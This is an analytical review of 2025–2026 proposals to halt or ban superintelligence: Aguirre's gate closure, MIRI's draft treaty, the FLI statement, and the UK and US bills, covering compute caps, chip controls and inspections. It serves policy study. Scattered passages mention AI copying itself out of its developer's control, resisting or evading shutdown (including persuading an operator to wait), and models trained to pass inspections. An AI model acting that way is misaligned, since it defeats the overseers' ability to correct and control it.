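Aguirre's American pause is the first of four steps in an example of a "gate closure", which Keep the Future Human gives in this order:

1. The US government's request to stop runs above 10²⁷ FLOP covers companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips.
2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States, including foreign ones, register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers build in controls, and any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
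3. The United States, China and other countries that can manufacture advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the IAEA. Members restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stay out, and receive technical help with managing their own AI.
4. The chips report their use directly to the agency. It agrees on limits with the member states, which then have legal force in each of them. The agency can lower a limit when algorithms improve, or raise it if researchers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

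The condition about American-made chips would cover less than it seems to because, as Aguirre notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of the relevant chips. Step 1 would therefore depend mostly on the condition about doing business in the United States. Aguirre doesn't specify whether a member could veto a change to the caps in step 4. This matters most when the agency wants to lower a cap, because a country with a training run near the limit would have a strong reason to delay the change.

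Aguirre doesn't think a national prohibition is enough without an international agreement, because companies can generally avoid it by moving abroad. He also doubts that outsiders can stop a great power from developing something it badly wants, so the United States and China would each have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. The agreement would then assure each that the other was keeping to that decision.

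### Chips that need permission to run

Keep the Future Human relies on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. The chip signs messages with the key, and its owner can't read it. A governor, by default the company that sold the chip, could then enforce a metered licence. If a cluster runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and has a licence for 10²³ FLOP, it stops after 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, unless the governor issues another licence. Several governors could share the decision, for example by requiring any two of three to approve.

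The approved lists of connections could also limit computing speed. A model spread over many chips needs very fast links between them, so a short list limits how much hardware can work on it at once. Aguirre mentions that "more sophisticated means" are possible but doesn't describe them. The same key could also help locate a chip. If a chip returns a signed message within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

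With attested training, the hardware would produce cryptographic proof that a model came from particular code, data and amount of computation. An inspector could then check a developer's declared computation total without seeing the model.

The precedents for these controls are partial. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and IBM and Intel sell server capacity that customers pay to unlock. These products show that a manufacturer can keep some control over hardware after selling it, but they don't measure the computation in a training run. Aguirre expects software updates to provide a first version of his controls and later generations of hardware to provide robust ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that robust controls were still missing in 2026.

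The precedents also involve weaker attackers. A phone's security mostly has to stop thieves, while an AI chip would have to resist its own owner, who might be a government with a well-equipped laboratory and years to work on it. Aguirre would presumably reply that attacking hardware is harder than rewriting software. That would make cheating slower and more expensive, but a rival state still wouldn't know how much cheating to expect.

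The system also has a political drawback. Aguirre would limit the reports to usage data, with no access to anyone's model, but he concedes that within a country it would look a lot like nationalizing computation.

### The research behind each measure

The essay's website, in Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, describes all four measures as possible with today's technology. This is fair for a first version of some of them, but the full plan needs work of very different kinds:

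- Oversight needs an agreed way to count operations, and later a way to certify the totals cryptographically. Developers can start with estimates, so missing research would delay the later stages but not the first.
- The caps need secure chips. They also need a much better understanding of how computation relates to danger, since without it the agency in step 4 would be guessing whenever it moved a limit.
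- Liability needs tests for "weak", "narrow" and "passive" that a court can apply. Passivity is the hardest, because the exemption covers only systems that stay passive "even under modest modification", and someone would have to show what an outsider with ordinary skills could turn a model into.
- The upper tiers need a way to put a believable number on the risk from a general AI system, and at the top a way to guarantee control over an AGI.

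The last item is by far the furthest from completion. The Future of Life Institute compares it to nuclear regulation, in which a company has to calculate that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Nuclear engineers can calculate this risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no parts like that. The institute proposes having AI write ordinary, provable code that does what the network has learned to do, then deploying that code instead of the network.

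In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a government "Apollo project" to pay for much of this. The project would develop secure chips and the infrastructure to manage them, methods for proving that an AI has features such as an off switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software in a verifiably secure form. In 2025 such proofs worked only for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre expected AI to extend them. AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so that expectation looks reasonable. But someone still has to specify what to prove. For example, proving that a system never resists being turned off requires a mathematical definition of resistance that covers persuading the operator to wait.

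### A Better Path

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute widened the campaign from AGI and superintelligence to the replacement of people. The institute wrote the preamble for a January meeting in New Orleans, held under the title of Aguirre's essay. The preamble warned of a "race to replace" people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Its endorsers include ControlAI, but also groups one would not expect to campaign for limits on computing power, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

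*A Better Path for AI* came out in May. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Pope Leo XIV on AI* presents it as a continuation of the declaration, with the principles of Aguirre's essay added. Donline (2026), a signatory of the declaration, reposted what appears to be the launch message. It lists an "autonomy-responsibility framework", tiered assurance, compute governance and Tool AI. The essay's main elements therefore all remain in some form, with oversight and caps apparently combined under compute governance.

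The emphasis has changed, though. In the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre discusses races for attention, attachment and automation alongside the race for superintelligence. The essay had treated addictive feeds and lost jobs mainly as problems to manage once the gates were closed. The liability proposal also seems to put more weight on autonomy alone. In the essay, strict liability applies to systems that combine all three properties, whereas the new framework is meant to create "market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents". Companies now sell agents widely, so this would affect many more products. The launch message promises to close the path to superintelligence through compute governance but gives no number for the cap. It also lists the technical requirements for "meaningful human control" among the questions the declaration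 left open.

The international step has barely begun. According to the Future of Life Institute, the United States announced in May that it would start talks with China on AI safeguards, covering autonomous weapons, unexpected model behavior and the misuse of open models. The listed topics did not include a limit on computation. In September, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

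## MIRI's proposed agreement and research agenda for an international halt

Unlike ControlAI and Aguirre, who both start with laws in individual countries, MIRI's Technical Governance Team starts with the United States and China together. It expects a pause by just one of them to gain only a few months. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions that bear on them. The team's draft agreement followed in November 2025 and answers some of those questions as treaty text. Scher and colleagues have since revised the agreement and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

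### Four scenarios

In Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch scenario, governments leave AI companies mostly alone, roughly as they did in early 2025. Barnett and Scher don't think this can last, because no government will ignore private products that can help people build weapons. While it does last, companies race each other, foreign states steal models that no company can yet protect, and anyone can download powerful open models. Barnett and Scher don't share the hope that defensive technology could keep up with the dangers, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

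In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have described versions of this. The plan would keep powerful AI away from terrorists, but the United States would have to hold a large lead, avoid sabotage and war, and stay in control of AI that was rapidly improving itself. Barnett and Scher think it would probably lose control. In their view, nobody can win such a race, because a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction whoever built it.

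In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, great powers hold each other back by threatening to attack any AI project that gets too far ahead. This works only if each country can see what the others are doing and can stop it in time. Security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign intelligence services. That balance may exist while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but it could disappear if training needed far fewer.

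The team favors the Off Switch and Halt scenario. The Off Switch is the ability to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and the Halt is an actual stop, possibly for decades. A government that doubts the risk of extinction may still want the Off Switch for emergencies. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low in this scenario, and the risk of a permanent bad regime as medium. They rate the risk of loss of control as low in no other scenario.

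These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they seem to apply to a Halt that stays in place. The authors list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but the ratings don't appear to account for the risk that a Halt collapses halfway. The low rating for the risk of war also fits poorly with the later draft agreement, which permits air strikes on data centres as a last resort.

### What researchers would need to find out

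Barnett and Scher group the questions about a Halt by when governments would need the answers. A few examples from each group give an idea of how much was still open in 2025:

- Designing the Off Switch: If the US president wanted to stop AI development tomorrow, what legal powers would apply? How far could AI spread before an Off Switch became impossible? How many false alarms should its operators accept to avoid acting too late?
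- Responding to an emergency: How would the world shut down an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control? What kind of incident would convince the people who make decisions?
- Pausing for months or years: Where are the chips? Can inspectors rule out dangerous training in a data centre if they can only measure its power use or restrict its network connections? How long would North Korea take to produce a chip as good as the H100?
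- Halting for decades: Which AI systems could people safely keep using? How could a Halt survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did? How can governments control the world's computing power without someone using it to build a dictatorship?

Barnett and Scher consider persuading decision makers the hardest part of building an Off Switch. They leave most questions about what to do during a long Halt for later, when they expect more people to be working on them. They also don't lay out the alignment research that would end a Halt, and they say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence.

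### How much training the draft allows

The draft agreement creates an Executive Council that decides by consensus and at first includes only the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the records, coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules, but either council member can veto its decisions.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so enforcement relies mainly on another clause. If someone develops AI without authorization and breaks the training limits, the parties assume that the aim was superintelligence, which means they only have to measure computation.

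Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to show the technical body its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university would need an American and a Chinese signature for any run that would take 16 H100s much more than a week. The code may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if its abilities look worrying. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training unless the body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

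Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ because they didn't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They point out that a limit below the current level has precedents, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

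The limit for post-training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. It is meant mainly for existing models, 50 to 100 of which had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so governments can't stop people from running them, but might be able to stop people from improving them much. 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens. The draft sets the limit per run and doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs, but only if each run was above 10²² FLOP and the developer reported it.

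### Where the chips go

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. Owners would keep their chips and could go on using them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move.

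Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training, even under favourable assumptions. The post-training limit is ten times lower, so under the same assumptions a group with 16 undeclared chips could break it in about ten weeks, although it would be committing an offence.

An appendix to the draft proposes finding the largest clusters first:

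| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, authorities would reach each size of cluster at about the time it could finish a prohibited run, or shortly before. But this schedule doesn't quite match the treaty text. Article V gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, while by the appendix's estimate the smallest would take up to two years. MIRI also expects clusters below 100 chips to be hard to find.

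Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips are being used for. The draft lets them install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also replace fast network cables with slow ones, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. If none of this gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

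New chips would be supervised from the factory onwards, and any plant that the technical body can't monitor would have to stop making them. China doesn't recognize Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members generally couldn't sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

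### The ban on research

Article VIII would restrict research into training methods that significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs. It would also restrict research into spreading training across unmonitored sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing those chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could work on controlled topics under supervision, but nobody could conduct, fund, supervise, teach or publish research on prohibited ones. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

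Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

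The case against such a ban is strong. Officials would have to judge whether an idea is likely to make AI "significantly" more capable, often before anyone has tried it, and a researcher who disagreed couldn't publish the evidence. The ban could also slow safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more capable as well. In the United States, the ban might be unconstitutional. The draft's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Finally, inspectors might be unable to detect a few people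 working on a new idea with ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues propose the research ban reluctantly. They argue that nothing milder would work, because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, and algorithms could keep improving if only computation were limited. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to one chip in about two and a half years to offer the same protection. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They also argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep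 their jobs, so ending publication and funding would already have a large effect.

A long halt based on compute limits probably needs some limit on research, but it is much less clear whether governments could enforce one. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group might develop a different kind of AI on commonly available hardware, and a breakthrough of that kind would do the most damage to the compute limits. Interviews and employment records also work only for research that people do. AI systems now do part of the research at the leading companies, so a company could make progress on a prohibited topic with very few people to interview. Scher and colleagues hope that the ban would do little harm to academic freedom outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

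### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council has to approve every inspection by consensus, and the host then has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To check on each other, they would depend heavily on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, and members would have to offer whistleblowers asylum.

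Article XII lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the facility. It must say publicly what it is attacking and under what conditions it will stop, and it may not annex territory. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but countries outside the agreement are not bound by this promise and might well respond to a strike as an act of war. Scher and colleagues still want the threat in writing, because they think it deters better if everyone knows when it applies.

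A country may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after leaving it can still be a target under Article XII. MIRI admits that such rules may not hold. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons despite sanctions. MIRI mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

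The treaty text doesn't say when the halt should end. Both council members would have to agree to relax the training limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. The veto also makes it harder to tighten the limits. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

### From today's world to the full agreement

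Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Appendix C describes six stages as one hypothetical path, which the authors don't present as a recommendation. It says fairly little about what each stage would need, but much of that follows from the articles themselves:

| Stage | What governments do | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | The United States and China renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and research at home | Basic methods for counting chips |
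| 2. Regular disclosure | They exchange yearly confidential reports on major AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance | National chip records, secure channels and an agreed size above which a run counts as large |
| 3. Negotiated limits | They negotiate the restrictions and test ways to check how chips are used | Working prototypes for verification, and evidence about which training runs are dangerous |
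| 4. Full agreement | All the articles take effect | Trained inspectors, a list of approved training methods and clear boundaries for restricted research |
| 5. Preparing for superintelligence | Countries work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power | A way to do alignment research within the restrictions |
| 6. Safe development | Countries put the solutions into practice | Solutions that experts agree will work |

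Stage 1 needs hardly any new science. The US–China talks announced in May 2026 could become part of it, though they fall well short of what it describes. Stage 3 is the first to depend on technology that isn't ready. The authors estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use and withstand covert tampering by a state. Human inspectors could start sooner. Stages 5 and 6 depend on alignment research.

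Scher and colleagues want limits in force before anyone trains a dangerous system, but their path has no dates, and it places no binding limit on training until Stage 4. If the first three stages took five years, the limits might take effect too late to prevent such training. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could make governments move much faster.

ControlAI and Aguirre avoid this delay by putting national limits first and negotiating afterwards, but the first country to act then risks others not following. Once in force, MIRI's agreement would be the strictest of the three. It monitors clusters of more than 16 H100s, while ControlAI's regulation starts at about 100 and Aguirre's remote permits at about 1,000. ControlAI would stop AI from improving AI but let people continue their research, and Aguirre would leave most research to companies under licences and liability.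 Only MIRI would also stop much of the research done by people. But its draft lets people keep using today's models, some of which might fail the safety requirements in the other two plans.

### What the authors assume and concede

Barnett and Scher list the assumptions readers are most likely to reject. They assume that alignment is a hard technical problem, that AI will go from roughly human to superhuman ability in less than ten years, and that defensive technology often won't be enough. They also assume that a long international halt is politically and technically possible, which is what a sceptic would most want them to prove.

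The length of the halt depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope to have AI do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while a system strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. That is a good reason not to rely on automated research, but it doesn't show that the work would take decades. Scher and colleagues themselves say that even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

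They are fairly confident about the technical side and write that the agreement would be sufficient if governments implemented it "today". In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher was more cautious, acknowledging that some verification methods might not work and that benign AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity.

The agreement would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose commercial or military secrets. Governments could also abuse their control over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. But those people could use it to rule only if they had aligned it, which Scher and colleagues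 consider unlikely. If they are right, the comparison should be between a risk of authoritarianism under the agreement and a risk of extinction without it, and the agreement would still look better on their assumptions.

The agreement also keeps existing chips so that people can continue using AI. This gives other countries little time to react if a member openly breaks the rules, since 10,000 H100s can reach the training limit in just over a day. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A secret project inside a member state would be even harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues write that leaders who feared one might have to weigh that danger against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

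## From the 2025 statement to the bills of 2026

The demand for a ban reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Less than a year later, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced bills to enact a ban.

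### A coalition around one sentence

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists first signatories of the statement who agree on little else. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders and Prince Harry also signed. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day. Soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at about 65,000, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. That was roughly twice as many as signed the 2023 letter.

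The signatories interpret the sentence differently. Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which he said would require designing AI that is incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Some of them would probably not have signed a longer text that included a compute cap or named a regulator.

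The institute published a national US poll with the statement. 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% supported robust regulation of AI. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. The poll doesn't support the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the 95% are everyone who didn't choose the status quo and may include people who want only moderate rules or have no opinion. The 64% figure is more useful because it comes close to the statement's first condition. But a campaigning organization released the poll, and answers about an unfamiliar technology can depend heavily on how the interviewer describes it.

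### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge when to lift it. Scientific consensus is hard to identify in a field whose leading figures disagree this much. In a January 2026 House of Lords debate on a moratorium, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Tarassenko contrasted Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks language models won't lead to it. A body that could choose which experts to consult could largely determine whether it found a consensus. The consensus condition may also be circular, since scientists might not agree that superintelligence is controllable until someone has built something close to it.

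"Public buy-in" is equally undefined. A poll, a referendum or a legislative vote might count, in one country or in all of them. The institute's poll provides a baseline for the United States but doesn't set the level of support that would count as consent.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* makes this complaint more generally, criticizing plans that leave the hardest part to someone else. Its example is evaluators such as METR, which in ControlAI's view can only hope that a company or government acts on their results. The same criticism would apply to the Statement on Superintelligence if it were treated as a plan.

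Russell makes the main defence in his comment, arguing that it is modest to ask developers to show that their technology is safe first, since by their own account it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this view, the details can wait for legislation. Lord Hunt, who opened the Lords debate, offered a precedent from a colleague. In the 1980s the Warnock committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two. The committee settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and its rule helped set a standard in other countries.

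This is a good argument for deciding early but a weaker one for leaving the means open, because anyone can count 14 days and the statement has no such number. The Future of Life Institute could have taken numbers from the plan that its executive director, Aguirre, had published seven months earlier. Leaving them out made the statement easier to sign, but it also means the 65,000 signatures aren't endorsements of compute caps, licences or inspections.

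### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is a two-step method for turning a demand into a law. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each of them to take a public position. Anyone can do this without joining ControlAI. The organization contrasts this plan with quietly placing trusted people in AI companies and governments, which it considers undemocratic and hard to expand because the number of influential jobs is limited.

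The first trial was in Britain, where ControlAI reports that over 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly supported its campaign in less than three months. They were more than one in three of those it had briefed, which implies it had briefed about 60 at most. The number of supporters had passed 125 by the time Sobel, the Labour MP who would introduce the bill, wrote about it for PoliticsHome.

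These figures are good for a small campaign, but they measure something weaker than support for a ban. The 125 recognized superintelligence as a security threat and supported "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". In September 2026, MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the ban itself and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports just over 70 signatures, including those of 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The success rate per briefing is also hard to interpret, because politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction risk are probably more open to the message than those who decline.

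Peers raised the bill's main ideas in Parliament months before the bill was introduced. On 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged the government to recognize the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international prohibition. Lord Hunt's debate followed three weeks later, and he thanked ControlAI for its support. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, and wanted companies to report on their AI work instead. Lord Tarassenko considered a moratorium unenforceable. He asked the government to consult on requiring companies to give the AI Security Institute access to their models, which it could test only by voluntary agreement.

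Sobel had also worked with ControlAI on a narrower measure, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It would amend a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Over ten MPs supported it.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told the Commons a superintelligence in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI had written the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

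ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence, punishable by up to life in prison. It would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources, AI skills and research goals that bring superintelligence closer. The Home Secretary would hold most of the powers.

The monitoring starts with the companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary could designate any of them as a regulated provider, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. A regulated provider would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the provider knows, what it is used for. It would also regularly report to the government its total capacity and the share going to any customer that gets more than a certain percentage. Every provider, regulated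 or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

A percentage threshold may miss large users. If the government set it at 5%, a developer that rented 4% of the capacity of each of five providers wouldn't appear in any return. Even 4% of one very large provider's capacity could be more chips than a small provider owns. Officials could still find such a developer by asking for all the customer registers and adding up the entries, but the draft doesn't require them to.

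Inspectors could make a "challenge inspection" of anyone with duties under the monitoring rules, or anyone the Home Secretary reasonably suspects of developing superintelligence or pursuing a prohibited research goal. They could enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records and demand explanations, and the draft doesn't require a warrant. They could also operate and test the company's AI, and forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results. This is a sensible precaution, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Under the draft one minister decides on inspections, whereas under MIRI's treaty the United States and China could each veto one.

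The draft would give the Home Secretary two ways to stop a project. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice on a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law, or is likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence. The notice could halt an activity or the use of particular machines. An emergency direction could do much the same to a company that has broken no rule, if one of its systems is approaching a dangerous level of skill. It would last six months at most, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. Suspension notices have no maximum length, and the draft creates no appeal against them, so a company would presumably have to challenge one in the ordinary courts.

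The draft covers work if a substantial part of the steps takes place in Britain, and organizational steps count, so a London laboratory that trained its models in an American data centre might still commit an offence. Work done entirely abroad would be legal, and the draft addresses it through diplomacy. The Home Secretary would have to seek a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months, and publish negotiating objectives in the first annual report. The draft names the Five Eyes, Britain's closest intelligence partners, as governments to talk to. Talks with China, which would come under "other states", would be at the minister's discretion. The government would also have to plan for the possibility that someone builds superintelligence anyway, and hold exercises for it every six months.

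Unlike ControlAI's earlier plans, the draft contains no licensing system and no FLOP threshold. *A Narrow Path* has both, and ControlAI's policy briefs also call for licences. Under the draft, a developer wouldn't need approval before a large training run, but would have to follow the government's precautions during it. The bill is easier to introduce because nobody has to defend a threshold, but much of the work moves from the developer to the inspectors, who would have to notice that something is wrong.

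The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach", though ministers were exploring narrower action on risks to national security. This was consistent with a minister's answer in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the legislation that a minister pointed to in July 2026 was a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

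The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, mainly because they run out of parliamentary time. This one is therefore very unlikely to become law, even if many members of either House sympathise with it.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress had passed an AI safety law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, cited the 2023 pause letter and AI executives who had said they would slow down if others did. On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial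 Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced AI below that level. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the sequence:

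1. Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations stops at once.
2. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board, writes safety rules.
3. The pause ends when the department has all its staff and has set clear rules.
4. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI needs a charter from the department.
5. The company submits a plan before it develops a system, and needs final approval before it releases one to the public.

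While the pause lasted, this would be much stricter than the plans of ControlAI and Aguirre, which put the ceiling a hundred times higher. Only MIRI's limit is lower. The model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would remain legal under the pause. With about 24 trillion tokens it would cross the line:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

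The pause would end for administrative reasons. Ending it wouldn't require scientists to agree, so a department with weak rules and a full staff could do it within months. A president who opposed the scheme might instead leave posts empty, and the pause would continue by default. Neither outcome has much to do with whether advanced AI has become safer.

Neither bill keeps the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, and the British draft has no procedure for lifting its ban either. Of the signatories' readings of the statement, Fry's is closest to both bills. A later legislature could repeal either law, but neither bill sets a test for showing that the control problem has been solved or names an official to review the evidence.

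According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, the department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. US policy would be to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad.

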